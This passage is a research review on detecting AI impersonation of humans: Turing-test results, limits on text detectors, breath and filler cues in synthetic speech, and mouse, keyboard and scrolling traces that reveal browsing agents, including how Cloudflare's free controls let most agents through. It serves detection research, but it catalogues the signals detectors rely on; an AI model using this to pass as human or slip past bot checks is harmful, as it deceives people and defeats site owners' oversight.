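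Without the persona, GPT-4.5 scored only 36% and Llama 38%. GPT-4o, tested only without a persona, scored 21%, about the same as ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The persona therefore made a bigger difference than the choice between these models. Personas didn't help in the social media study, but those described particular users and were tested against a trained classifier, while this one only had to sound plausible to a stranger.

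Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. If they had been unable to tell it from people, the score would have been 50%, so they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing all their verdicts would have made them right 73% of the time.

Judges most often cited style, such as a typo, but they were more accurate when they cited how directly someone handled a question, or that someone didn't know a thing "any AI should know". Small talk about the weather or personal experiences helped them least. Models show ignorance less often than people do, and have to feign it to pass as human.

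In an earlier experiment with a slightly easier format, each judge talked to either a person or a machine. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people human 67% of the time (Jones and Bergen, 2024, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*).

Some readers are far better than these judges. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired five people who often used AI for writing and showed them 300 articles, half of them AI-generated. Their majority vote was wrong about one article. Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles in the first batch as AI-generated, along with about 52% of the human ones. They were practically guessing, but were nearly as confident as the frequent users.

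The experts looked for overused words and formulaic structure, but also noticed when ordinary habits were missing. For example, journalists repeat "says", while models switch to "notes" or "explains". This helped them identify articles by o1-pro, a stronger model that OpenAI released during the study. The experts' majority vote caught 29 of its 30 articles, and GPTZero caught 23. When o1-pro was instructed to sound more human, the experts caught all 30 articles and GPTZero caught 14.

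Individual experts were less dependable. One caught between 87% and 100% of AI articles in the earlier batches but only 17% of those by o1-pro, and none when the model was instructed to sound human. That person relied too heavily on informality as a sign of human writing. The researchers chose four of the five experts because their backgrounds resembled that of an annotator who had done very well, so the group's results are weak evidence about frequent AI users in general.

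Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between judges' accuracy and how often they used chatbots. The most likely reasons the experts' results differed are the amount of text and the kind of experience. A game had a median of only eight messages, while an article could run to nearly 1,000 words, and people learn more about the patterns in AI prose by editing it than by asking a chatbot questions. None of the articles the experts judged came from a model fine-tuned on an author's work, so they may not do as well on such text.

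### How hard detection could become

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every possible detector. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. For any set of texts, such as those a detector would flag, a machine text and a human text each have some chance of belonging to it. TV is the largest gap between those two chances over all possible sets. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common.

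It follows that a detector's true positive rate can never exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. The AUC also equals the area under a graph of the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Drawing the highest graph that this rule allows and calculating the area gives:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.1, the best possible AUC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, not much better than guessing. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% could catch at most 11% of machine texts. Sadasivan and colleagues suggest that TV may shrink as models improve.

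The fine-tuned models are still far above a TV of 0.1. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, no detector's accuracy can exceed (1 + TV)/2, so a classifier that is 71.6% accurate on fine-tuned GPT-4o's tweets implies a TV of at least 0.43 in that test. Commercial detectors fail on such text because of the features they have learned to detect, not because of a mathematical limit.

Detection can still be possible when the TV is small, if there are several texts from the same source. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit applies to all the text a detector examines at once. If the distributions differ at all, the TV between collections of independent texts approaches 1 as the collections grow.

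How quickly this happens depends on the kind of difference. The table gives the best possible AUC for two invented cases, both with a TV of 0.1 for a single text. In the middle column, 10% of machine texts are ones no person would write, 10% of human texts are ones the machine would never write, and the remaining human and machine texts are indistinguishable. In the last column, the only difference is a habit that appears in 55% of human texts and 45% of machine texts.

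| Independent texts from one source | Some texts are unmistakable | One habit differs in frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.999 | 0.78 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.92 |

Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that the number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the distance quadruples the number. The last column follows this pattern, although fewer texts can be enough when some are unmistakable. They also report that a simple classifier's AUC on real data rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two. If the classifier's scores followed a normal distribution, a second independent text should have raised the AUC only to about 0.81, so the way the researchers built the pairs may have contributed to the increase.

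A platform that can read hundreds of posts by one account is much better placed to detect machine-generated text than a teacher with a single essay. If the classifier with 71.6% accuracy made independent errors, a majority vote over 21 tweets from one account would be right about 98% of the time. But posts by one account often share a subject and a mood, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that such dependence raises the number of texts needed. More posts also don't help a detector that can't distinguish human from machine text at all. GPTZero correctly classified 49.4% of a mix of human tweets and fine-tuned GPT-4o tweets, so a majority vote over 21 of its verdicts would be no better than a guess.

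## Breath, hesitation and interruption in synthetic speech

Training data leaves out more of what people do when they speak than when they write. Transcribers drop many "um"s, as in the example of the caller who promises to send a form, and studio editors may cut the breaths. A recording of only the caller also omits the listener, who may have said "mm-hm" or tried to interrupt.

These omissions affect different parts of a voice system. The language model that writes an assistant's words learns mostly from text, where "um" is rare. A text-to-speech model, which turns written words into sound, often learns from people reading aloud, who hesitate less than people in conversation. Only recordings of conversations can show a model when people talk over each other.

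"Um" and "uh" are filled pauses, or fillers. They are a kind of disfluency, as are repeated words and abandoned starts. A listener response, or backchannel, is a short sound such as "mm-hm" that shows attention without taking over the conversation. Prosody is the pitch, rhythm and stress of speech. Jitter and shimmer are much finer irregularities between consecutive cycles of the vocal folds, which each last about 10 milliseconds in a voice with a pitch of 100 hertz. Jitter is variation in the length of the cycles, and shimmer is variation in their loudness.

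A lack of hesitation is a much stronger sign of a machine than a lack of swearing, because people hesitate often. *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (2026) found filled pauses or immediately repeated words in 19.8% of sentences from CANDOR, a collection of recorded conversations. If a machine never hesitated, 21 independent fluent sentences would be about 100 times as likely to come from it as from a person, whereas the swearing example needed 240 messages. As with swearing, the number needed in practice is higher, because real sentences aren't independent and people differ.

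### A Turing test for voices

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a Turing test on nine speech-to-speech systems, which listen to speech and answer aloud. The systems included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K1.5. The researchers recruited 28 speakers to record conversations of 20 to 60 seconds with them. Many prompts gave the system a human role, such as a taxi driver or the speaker's mother, and the researchers discarded recordings in which the system revealed that it was an AI.

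In an online game, 397 people listened to these recordings and to conversations between two people, then judged whether the second speaker was human. They had made 2,968 judgements by September 2025. The game also included dialogues in which text-to-speech models read out prepared scripts.

| Second speaker | Judged human in English | Judged human in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 87% | 70% |
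| Speech-to-speech systems | 7–31% | 10–23% |
| Text-to-speech models reading scripts | 26% and 38% | 37% |

None of the systems came close to passing, although GPT-4.5 with a persona had passed a text-based test. The systems' ranking is much less certain, because each had only nine test dialogues per language. Kimi K1.5 did best in English with 31% but scored only 11% in Chinese. Listeners also mistook real people for machines in 13% of English cases and 30% of Chinese ones, so a listener's suspicion alone is weak evidence.

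The scripted dialogues did better than most of the systems. Some scripts were lightly reworded human conversations, and GPT-4o wrote the others with instructions to include fillers and interjections. Li and colleagues conclude that the systems have problems with how they take part in a conversation as well as with voice quality. However, the scripted dialogues used clones of the volunteers' voices, which may have improved their results.

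Thirty-six graduate students rated the second speaker on 18 dimensions, from 1 for machine-like to 5 for human-like, to identify what distinguished the systems from people. The systems scored close to people on remembering the conversation, reasoning coherently and pronouncing words correctly. They did worse on rhythm, intonation and stress, and they used few fillers, breath sounds or vague expressions such as "probably". The emotion in their voices was even less convincing than the emotion in their words. They also agreed, thanked and apologised too much and spoke in a formal, written style. The excessive politeness may come from assistant training, but the study included no base models for comparison.

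Three experts who knew which speakers were machines revised 29% of these ratings, by about two points on average, so the ratings aren't fully independent of that knowledge. A classifier trained on the ratings was 88% accurate before the revision and 96% accurate after it, compared with 73% for human judges. The revision may have corrected careless ratings, but it may also have moved some ratings towards what the experts expected of a machine.

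Li and colleagues also removed many human dialogues with interruptions from the test because the systems couldn't yet interrupt in the same way. They made the pauses between speakers similar in all the recordings, partly to remove network delays. These changes made it easier to compare voices and wording, but listeners could no longer notice two likely signs of a machine, that it never interrupted or always answered late.

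In a live call, a delay before answering can be a strong clue that a voice is synthetic. People usually leave only 110 to 130 milliseconds between turns, according to research cited by Wang, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) in *Prompts versus Rules*. Their simulated caller waits for 500 milliseconds of silence before it starts to prepare an answer. That delay comes from the software, so more training data wouldn't remove it.

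### Detecting fake speech by its breathing

People take about 8 to 14 breaths a minute while speaking. In *Every Breath You Don't Take*, Layton, de Andrade and colleagues (2024) tested whether breathing is enough to distinguish human voices from synthetic ones. They trained a small neural network to find breaths, using about five hours of podcasts in which annotators had marked every breath. They then ran it on audio versions of news articles and calculated three numbers for each article: breaths per minute, average breath length and average time between breaths. A simple classifier used only these numbers to decide whether a person or a machine had read the article.

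The breath-based classifier correctly labelled all 232 test articles, 205 of them synthetic and 27 read by people. With only 27 human articles, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 13%. The test articles also came from just two news outlets, one that used synthetic voices and one that used human readers, so any difference in how the outlets edited breaths would have affected the result. The classifier made six mistakes on the 101 articles it had learned from, which came from two other outlets, and five of those mistakes were on human readers. Layton and colleagues expect their method to do worse if synthetic voices start to breathe often.

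The researchers avoided the usual benchmark, ASVspoof 2021, because 93% of its clips are shorter than five seconds, too short to expect a breath in each. Its real and fake clips also differ in the length of the silence at the beginning and end, so a detector could do well without analysing the speech. An earlier detector used both breaths and silences, so it is hard to know whether the breaths helped.

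More recent detectors combine breathing with other evidence. In *BreathNet*, Ye, Kang and colleagues (2026) added breath cues to a large neural detector and reached an equal error rate of 4.94% on ASVspoof 5, a newer benchmark. The detector also uses many other features of the sound, so this figure doesn't show how much the breath cues contributed.

In *An Initial Study of Physiological Markers for Deepfake Speech Detection*, Staněk, Frič and colleagues (2026) tested whether physical signs of speech alone could identify fake recordings. They calculated 36 markers for each recording: 14 for breathing, 16 for the voice, including jitter and shimmer, and 6 for timing, including the frequency of filled pauses. They used about 12,000 real and 70,000 fake recordings from several public datasets, all in English and at least 14 seconds long. They then classified the recordings with logistic regression,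 which adds up the weighted markers, and with a support vector machine (SVM), which can draw more complicated boundaries.

| Test recordings | Equal error rate, logistic regression | Equal error rate, SVM |
|---|---|---|
| All datasets, also used for training | 27.60% | 21.40% |
| All but one pair of datasets, also used for training | 29.47% | 41.25% |
| The excluded pair | 32.77% | 37.83% |

Different classifiers produced the best results on familiar datasets (21.40%) and on the excluded pair (32.77%), so the gap between these results doesn't show how much either classifier deteriorated. The SVM's result also looks fragile, because removing the pair, only about 2% of the recordings, nearly doubled its error rate on the others.

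Differences between datasets could produce error rates of this size even if the markers carried no information about human speech. SpeechFake, the largest dataset, is 96% fake, and two smaller ones contain only fakes, while ASVspoof 5 is 69% fake. A detector that recognised only which dataset a recording came from could flag everything in the first three and a random 14% of ASVspoof 5. It would then wrongly flag about 27% of real recordings and miss about 27% of fakes, slightly better than logistic regression's 27.60%. The classifiers did not receive the datasets' names, but jitter and shimmer are sensitive to recording quality, which may differ between datasets.

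The result on the excluded pair is better evidence, because the classifier couldn't have learned what was typical of those recordings. However, the real recordings in that pair come from one collection, M-AILABS, and the fakes from another, MLAAD. Some datasets also don't identify their speakers or speech generators, so the same ones may appear in the training data.

In the logistic regression, more frequent breaths and longer pauses were signs of a person, while longer breaths and faster articulation were signs of a machine. One measure of shimmer was a strong sign of a person, and a closely related one was almost as strong a sign of a machine. Opposite weights like these often occur when two measures rise and fall together, so neither weight shows whether fakes have too much or too little shimmer. The frequency of filled pauses wasn't among the ten most influential markers.

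### Adding breath and hesitation through training data

Text-to-speech models can learn to produce breath sounds if their training text marks where breaths occur. In *Frame-Wise Breath Detection with Self-Training*, Yang, Koriyama and Saito (2024) built a detector that finds breaths in audiobook recordings and inserts a mark at the matching place in the text. They then trained VITS, a text-to-speech model, on the marked text, and it learned to produce a breath at each mark.

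The recordings of two speakers contained no breaths, but the model could produce breath sounds in both voices to some extent. It had apparently learned the sounds from other speakers, much as small language models learned a rare grammatical construction from related phrases. A synthetic voice can therefore include behaviours missing from the recordings of the person it copies.

The effect on listeners was small. When they paid attention to the breaths, they rated VITS 3.55 out of 5 for naturalness with breath marks and 3.34 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall naturalness hardly changed, at 3.37 with the marks and 3.35 without, compared with 4.03 for real recordings. Yang and colleagues copied the breath positions from a human reading of each test sentence, so they didn't test whether a system could place breaths itself, as it would have to in normal use.

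Hesitation is harder to supply because large collections of natural, accurately labelled disfluencies are scarce. Developers have generated examples instead. The synthetic data behind *SpokenUS* (2026), a simulated caller, follows rules based on guidelines for annotating real telephone conversations. The chance that a sentence of *L* words contains a disfluency is 1 − *b*^*L*, where *b* is a number below 1. If *b* were 0.98, a sentence of 5 words would have a 10% chance and one of 20 words a 33% chance. For most types of disfluency, the rules place half within two words of a detail the caller has to give and the rest anywhere in the sentence.

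These rules reproduce people's tendency to be more disfluent in long sentences and when they have to recall something. But they don't represent whether this caller finds this detail hard to remember.

Language models can write the hesitations too. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Synthetic Data Generation in Speech Dysfluency Detection*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet add repetitions, pauses and other disfluencies to sentences, then generated 12,790 hours of speech from them in 109 voices. They wanted to train software that detects stuttering, but the results are also relevant to making assistants sound human. Their detector's F1 scores were at least 0.99 on the synthetic speech. On real recordings of stuttering, even with three times as much training data, it scored between 0.68 and 0.93, depending on the type of disfluency.

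Zhang and colleagues suggest that the synthetic speech was easy because the language model's disfluencies followed consistent patterns. If so, a voice trained on such data could hesitate as often as a person and still be recognisable by how regular its hesitations are. The researchers also found that VITS pronounced "um" and "uh" poorly, so they used a different speech model for inserted words. VITS was trained on recordings of people reading sentences aloud, which probably contained few examples of either sound.

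Some speech models add fillers that aren't in the text they are given. Wang and Székely (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Speech Synthesis from a Large Discrete Token-based Speech Language Model*, tested Bark, which generates speech by predicting a sequence of sound tokens, much as a language model predicts text. In one of its ten voices, Bark added an average of 0.55 fillers per utterance. Four other voices added none, and the remaining five averaged 0.06 or fewer. VITS, which assigns a duration to each sound in the written text, added almost none in any voice.

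Wang and Székely infer from Bark's output that its training data mixed reading with spontaneous speech. A short recording sets each Bark voice, so a clip of someone speaking casually may make the model hesitate while a clip of someone reading does not. A smaller version of Bark gave similar results, which suggests that the model's size didn't produce the fillers. The software that counted the fillers missed some, so the true rates were higher.

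### Listening and interrupting in 2026

Most current voice systems almost never give listener responses. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 full-duplex models, which can listen and speak at the same time, in situations taken from real recordings or created for the test. Twelve gave a suitable listener response in fewer than 4% of the cases that called for one. GPT-Realtime-2.1 did so in 0.2% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in 1.0%. Moshi, an open model from 2024, reached 6.2%.

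The exception was Raon-SpeechChat, with 31%. Its developers gave it a special token for listener responses and trained it to use that token. The other models' shortfall therefore isn't an unavoidable limit of the technology. But even when Raon-SpeechChat responded at the right moment, what it did next fitted the response only 44% of the time.

A person wouldn't score 100% on this test either, because one listener may say "mm-hm" where another stays silent. Dong and colleagues didn't measure how often a second person would respond at the same moments. Still, a human listener seems unlikely to respond only once in 400 opportunities, so a listener's failure to respond at all during a long story could be a useful sign that the listener is a machine.

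The models also had difficulty with overlap. When a good reply would have started slightly before the other speaker finished, they managed this in 20.9% of cases on average, compared with 60.9% when a delayed reply was appropriate. The four commercial models interrupted in at most 8.8% of the situations that called for it, such as a safety problem. When someone interrupted them, they stopped every time, after about 1.6 to 2.4 seconds on average. People sometimes finish their sentence first, so always stopping might be a sign of synthetic speech.

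Moshi interrupted far more often, in 67.5% of the situations that called for it, but nothing it said served the purpose of the interruption. Counting its interruptions without considering their content would make it seem much more human than it sounds.

Models may not need to learn much more to produce the missing listener responses. Züfle, Polák and colleagues found in *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models* (2026) that the internal states of two full-duplex models already contained information about when a person would respond. As with the rare words that GRAFT recovered, the models had learned more than their usual output showed. The researchers added a small component that reads those states and makes the model produce a listener response once the estimated probability passes a threshold. The responses became more frequent and better timed, and human raters judged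 them on par with real ones.

However, developers may not want an assistant to copy everything people do. *DuplexGen* (2026) argues that models trained only on conversations between people may learn general timing but not what people expect in a particular situation. It therefore generates training dialogues whose turn-taking follows people's stated preferences. If callers prefer an assistant that never interrupts, training on those preferences would preserve the lack of interruptions as a sign of synthetic speech.

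Laughter is studied less in this work. It isn't one of the eight actions in Dong and colleagues' test. Li and colleagues' 18 dimensions include wordless sounds that express emotion, which count as machine-like if they are mechanical or badly placed. But this rating doesn't show how often a system laughs or whether it laughs at the right things.

### The right amount in the wrong place

A short instruction is enough to make a language model use fillers. Wang and colleagues had three models write a simulated caller's next reply at 299 points in recorded conversations. The researchers either gave the models no instruction about disfluencies or asked for them at one of three frequencies. They also tested a simple program that inserts fillers and repetitions at random between words. The table shows the number of fillers per 1,000 words and, in brackets, the share that fell on the first word of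 a reply.

| Instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 (0%) | 0 |
| Occasionally | 19 (67%) | 25 (18%) | 37 (53%) |
| In about half of sentences | 33 (65%) | 75 (28%) | 64 (57%) |
| In most sentences | 35 (63%) | 74 (38%) | 75 (60%) |
| *Random insertion, highest setting* | *84 (14%)* | *84 (14%)* | *84 (14%)* |

The models wrote practically no fillers unless instructed to. Wang and colleagues attribute this to post-training but couldn't check it, because the models are closed. The models also didn't follow the requested frequencies closely. When the instruction asked for disfluencies in most sentences, only 29% of GPT-4o mini's replies contained one.

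GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Pro put more than half of their fillers on the first word and then usually continued fluently, as in "Um, I'll send the form on Thursday." People hesitate at the start of a sentence too, but they also stop before a word or detail they have to search for, as in "I'll send the form on, um, Thursday." None of the models produced longer restarts like the caller's "I was gonna, no, hang on", although they had been told to include false starts.

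The fillers were also spread rather evenly across replies, as measured by the variance of the number of fillers per reply divided by its mean. Independent random placement at a constant rate gives about 1, and a lower value means the fillers are spread more evenly than chance would spread them. The prompted models scored between 0.6 and 1.0, while random insertion scored between 1.15 and 1.29, partly because longer replies offer more places for a filler. Wang and colleagues expect a ratio above 1 to be more natural, since people become less fluent when saying something more complex, but they had no human recordings to confirm this.

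Bark's most hesitant voice seems to have the opposite pattern. It averaged 0.55 fillers per utterance with a standard deviation of about 2.3, so the variance was nearly 10 times the mean. Most utterances must have had no fillers while a few had many, which could be as unlike human speech as an even spread.

Listener responses and interruptions can also occur in unnatural proportions. Wang and colleagues analysed 20 calls by the simulated caller in τ-Voice, a test for voice agents. While the agent is speaking, the software prompts a language model every two seconds to decide whether to interrupt and whether to give a listener response. Of 1,277 such decisions, 219 led to an interruption and only 13 to a listener response. This is partly because the model is instructed not to give a listener response when in doubt.

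The position of fillers could still reveal a machine that uses the right number of them, but collecting enough evidence would take time. Suppose people put 30% of their fillers on the first word of a turn (an invented figure) and a model puts 60% there. If each filler's position were independent of the others, about 24 fillers would favour a machine over a person by 100 to 1. At GPT-4o mini's highest rate, that is about 690 words, or four to five minutes of speech from one speaker. This test wouldn't work on GPT-5, which put less than 30% of its fillers on the first word at the lower settings. Researchers would need recordings of people making the same calls, with every filler marked, to find out whether position separates people from current models.

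## Mouse, keyboard and scrolling traces of browsing agents

Suppose an agent has filled in the form from the earlier examples and now needs to press "Submit". Its harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, which returns an action such as "click at (640, 412)". If the harness halved the screenshot's width and height before sending it, it doubles both coordinates to find the same spot on the real screen. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test for agents that operate computers, includes this conversion among the harness's tasks. The harness then passes the click to the software that controls the browser, and the page receives three events: the pointer moves to "Submit", the mouse button is pressed, and the mouse button is released.

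A person's click produces many more events. The logger that Kang and colleagues used recorded the pointer at most once every 16 milliseconds, so a hand that takes half a second to reach the button could leave about 30 positions.

The model's output already lacks pointer movement, because it gives one point and no route to it. Some harnesses accept slightly more detail. In *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use Salesforce's business software, the command for moving the pointer takes a destination and a duration in seconds, and the command for typing takes an optional delay between keys, but neither describes how a hand moves from one place to another.

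Other agents read the page's code, which lists its buttons, links and text fields. The model can then output "click element 17", and the harness looks up where that element is. The code may include a button further down the page, which an agent working from screenshots would have to scroll to see. Kang and colleagues built a page with a button that appeared only when the pointer rested on a panel. Of six agents, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it, and both read the page's structure. They may have found the button in the code without seeing it on the screen.

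How an agent reads a page doesn't determine how it acts on it. Skyvern looks at screenshots, but it also extracts a list of page elements and acts on them through Playwright, which explains why Kang and colleagues logged almost no key presses from it. The pointers of the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agents covered more than 150 pixels on one page, but that doesn't prove they moved as a hand would move them, because two isolated pointer events that far apart would give the same total.

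### What seven agents left behind

For *FP-Agent*, Wang and colleagues ran each of their seven agents about 1,000 times, divided equally among three tasks. The tasks were booking a flight, searching a shop for cheap keyboards, and reading a forum thread and posting a summary of it. The 56 students contributed 546 sessions.

None of the agents left a continuous pointer trail, but they entered text in very different ways. The times in the table are averages in milliseconds.

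| Visitor | How text arrived | Gap between keys | Time each key was held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Key presses | 120.4 | 97.5 |
| Skyvern | Key presses for up to 20 characters, the rest at once | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Browser Use | Key presses | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Manus | Key presses | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Claude for Chrome, when told to type | Key presses | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Claude for Chrome, by default | Whole field at once | – | – |
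| ChatGPT Agent | Pasted with Ctrl+V | – | 66.6 (paste keys only) |
| Atlas and Comet | Pasted | – | – |

The students also typed far less regularly. The gaps between their key presses had a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, compared with less than 1 millisecond for every agent that typed. The students often pressed the next key before releasing the previous one.

ChatGPT Agent could also be detected by its paste shortcut. Its browser sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V, but the agent still pressed Ctrl+V.

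The harness's code doesn't fully determine keystroke timings. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 milliseconds and a hold of 1 millisecond, but the website recorded a gap of about 5 milliseconds and a hold of about 10. Wang and colleagues think the browser queued the key events and then processed them in bursts. A slower or busier computer might therefore change the pattern.

Counting corrections would reveal little, because Manus and Skyvern pressed the delete key about as often as the students did, but at different moments. Manus pressed it before filling in a field. Skyvern typed an answer, deleted all of it and typed another with the same meaning. The students were probably fixing mistakes and changing their minds as they went. Fillers in speech can also appear at a normal rate but in unusual places.

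The agents' scrolling also took two main forms. Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to the same positions on a page, with a recorded duration of zero. Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Comet and ChatGPT Agent scrolled in several bursts, as an agent would if it had to look at a new screenshot after each one. Browser Use did both. The students generally scrolled further and for longer than the agents, though ChatGPT Agent exceeded them on both measures.

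Some of these signs are weak on their own. People also paste text, and password managers fill in whole fields at once. People who use a phone or navigate with the keyboard leave no pointer trail, so a missing trail is useful only if the visitor would normally be using a mouse.

### The classifier and the comparison with Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues summarised each session's typing, scrolling and pointer events in 50 features. They trained one classifier on these features and another on 418 properties of the browser, such as its fonts and screen size. Both classified each session as the work of a student or of one of the seven agents. The browser classifier reached an F1 score of only 0.82, mainly because several agents ran in identical browsers. The behavioural classifier made almost no mistakes, and a classifier trained on both sets of features made none.

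That perfect result comes from only about 109 human test sessions, so the true false positive rate could still be around 3%. The test sessions also came from the same tasks as the training sessions. When the researchers held out one task at a time, the behavioural classifier's F1 score was 0.80 on the forum, 0.74 in the shop and 0.63 for flight booking. Confusing one agent with another also lowers these scores, so they don't show how often the classifier mistook an agent for a student.

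Adding the browser properties raised the scores on unfamiliar tasks to between 0.93 and 0.97. But the students used their own computers, while each agent ran on a few test machines or in its provider's cloud. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise those machines.

The detector's accuracy kept improving for about three minutes when it used behaviour alone, by which time most agents had finished a task. Accuracy levelled off after about one minute when the detector also used browser properties.

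Wang and colleagues then turned on the free bot controls of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic. Cloudflare fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, while FP-Agent detected all seven. The other six agents completed all three tasks, although Cloudflare stopped some related requests from the servers of three of their providers.

This is good evidence that the free controls let most browsing agents through, but the comparison with FP-Agent is unequal because FP-Agent's classifier had been trained on the same agents on the same website. Cloudflare lists Manus in its directory of verified bots, so it probably blocked Manus because the agent had identified itself. Agents can also sign their requests to prove their identity, but nobody has to use an agent that does. The test didn't cover Cloudflare's paid products, which may analyse behaviour more closely.

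### Detectors that knew only people and bots

Choudhary and colleagues studied how detectors classify AI agents when their training data contains none. They trained four types of classifier on human sessions and simulated bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright.

| Type of classifier | Agent sessions called human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
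| SAINT, a transformer for tabular data | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | 0% |

They then trained classifiers with a third class, "agent". The classifiers made no mistakes about which sessions came from agents in 30 runs, which covered three types of classifier and ten random splits of the data.

Choudhary and colleagues say the classifiers originally mistook agents for people because the only labels were human and bot, and neither fit an agent. However, adding a third label also gave the classifiers their first examples of agents. As the researchers acknowledge, a two-label detector trained with those examples labelled as bots would have classified agents as bots. The missing examples are therefore enough to explain the original error. The third label is useful for separating agents from other bots, since a shop may want to admit a customer's agent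 and block a scraper.

They also call XGBoost's success a coincidence, because it relied on missing scroll events and pointer movement. But the three-class detectors relied on much the same absences. XGBoost may have learned these absences from simulated bots by luck, but they were real differences between the agents and the people.

### Automation or reasoning?

An agent pauses while the model selects its next steps, then carries out several actions in quick succession. Choudhary and colleagues had expected this pattern to show in the timing of an agent's actions, and four of their 17 behavioural features measured it.

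To see which features mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time for as long as the classifier still caught every agent. All four timing features were among the first ten removed. The two features left at the end were the number of pointer events per second and the variation in how long each click lasted. With just these two, the classifier caught every agent and never classified a person or a bot as an agent. Playwright's clicks lasted less than 2 milliseconds, compared with about 110 milliseconds for a person's. The researchers conclude that their classifier detects browser automation, not the reasoning of a language model.

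The evidence supports the conclusion, but a feature that can be removed without loss because the others make it unnecessary may still carry information. Pauses could distinguish agents from people fairly well where pointer events didn't already do so perfectly. Kang and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because a classifier that used only the timing of page requests reached an F1 score of 0.54 for people, compared with at least 0.72 for each of six agents.

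One classifier that used a single feature labelled every session as an agent's, so its detection rate and false positive rate were both 100%.

The human data is a more serious limitation. It came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, whereas the agent filled in forms, searched, read and logged in. The people had no reason to type or scroll, so a classifier could have separated the two groups by task alone.

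Choudhary and colleagues tested whether the difference in tasks explained the result by keeping only nine features that both kinds of task can produce, such as the shape of pointer movements and the length of clicks. The classifiers still found every agent, so the difference in tasks is an unlikely explanation. However, the human and agent sessions also came from different recording systems, which may log pointer events at different rates. In the FP-Agent study, students and agents did the same tasks on the same website, and the agents' pointer trail was missing there too.

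All the agent sessions used one model and one way of controlling the browser. Choudhary and colleagues expect similar results from other programs that control Chrome through the same interface, but haven't tested any. The 30 runs reused the same sessions, so they don't test this either.

### Changing the model or the harness

If the harness produces these traces, changing it should change them even when the model stays the same. Kang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini in three open-source harnesses, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern. With the three commercial agents and 30 people, this made seven groups, and a classifier distinguished all seven by behaviour without a mistake.

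Some of that success may not have depended on pointer or typing data. The features included which test pages a visitor had opened. The researchers had asked the people to complete every page, but Skyvern and the three commercial agents skipped the last one in all 30 trials, so a classifier could have separated those four agents from people by that feature alone. This doesn't explain how the classifier separated AutoGen from Browser Use, since neither skipped the page. AutoGen produced almost no key presses, while Browser Use produced many.

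In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, running 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in a single harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model only screenshots and carries out its actions through Playwright. The models answered two sets of questions using Wikipedia and worked through two sets of shopping tasks on Amazon. From each session the researchers calculated 41 features, such as the time between clicks, the depth of scrolling and the share of clicks that landed on links.

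The first row of the table comes from Kang and colleagues, and the others come from Lugoloobi and colleagues. The F1 scores are averages over all the groups the classifier had to tell apart.

| What the classifier had to identify | Test condition | F1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents, three of them with the same model, and people | Same tasks as in training | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 14 models | Same harness and tasks | 0.73–0.79 | 0.07 |
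| 14 models | Same harness and website, different tasks | 0.41–0.56 | 0.07 |
| 14 models | Same harness, different website | 0.26–0.30 | 0.07 |
| Six models | Same tasks, different harness | 0.10–0.21 | 0.17 |

When the harness is fixed, a classifier can still identify the model to some extent. The easiest to recognise was ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, with scores from 0.88 to 0.97. The hardest was GLM-4.6V-Flash, a small open model, which scored 0.45 on one set of shopping tasks. But a classifier trained on sessions from one harness did no better than guessing on sessions from the other, Browser Use. Training on both harnesses brought the score back up to between 0.74 and 0.81. The classifier evidently learns how a particular model behaves in a particular harness and, to a lesser degree, on a particular website.

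Recognising a model also takes many observations. The average score was 0.27 after 10 recorded events and reached 0.72 after about 100. The classifier had difficulty with models missing from its training data. For most of them, its AUC for detecting that a session came from an unknown model was above 0.6, and for GPT-5.4 it reached 0.84 on one set of Wikipedia questions. But Seed 2.0 Lite, which was very easy to recognise when it was in the training data, scored below 0.5 in three of the four task sets.

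These experiments included no human sessions, so they show only how the models differ from one another.

### How much comes from the model's choices

The most informative features were timings, such as the wait before the first action and the variation in the gaps between actions. A model's speed depends on its size, how much it writes before it acts, and the computers it runs on, so a classifier might be recognising the hardware in a data centre rather than the agent's behaviour.

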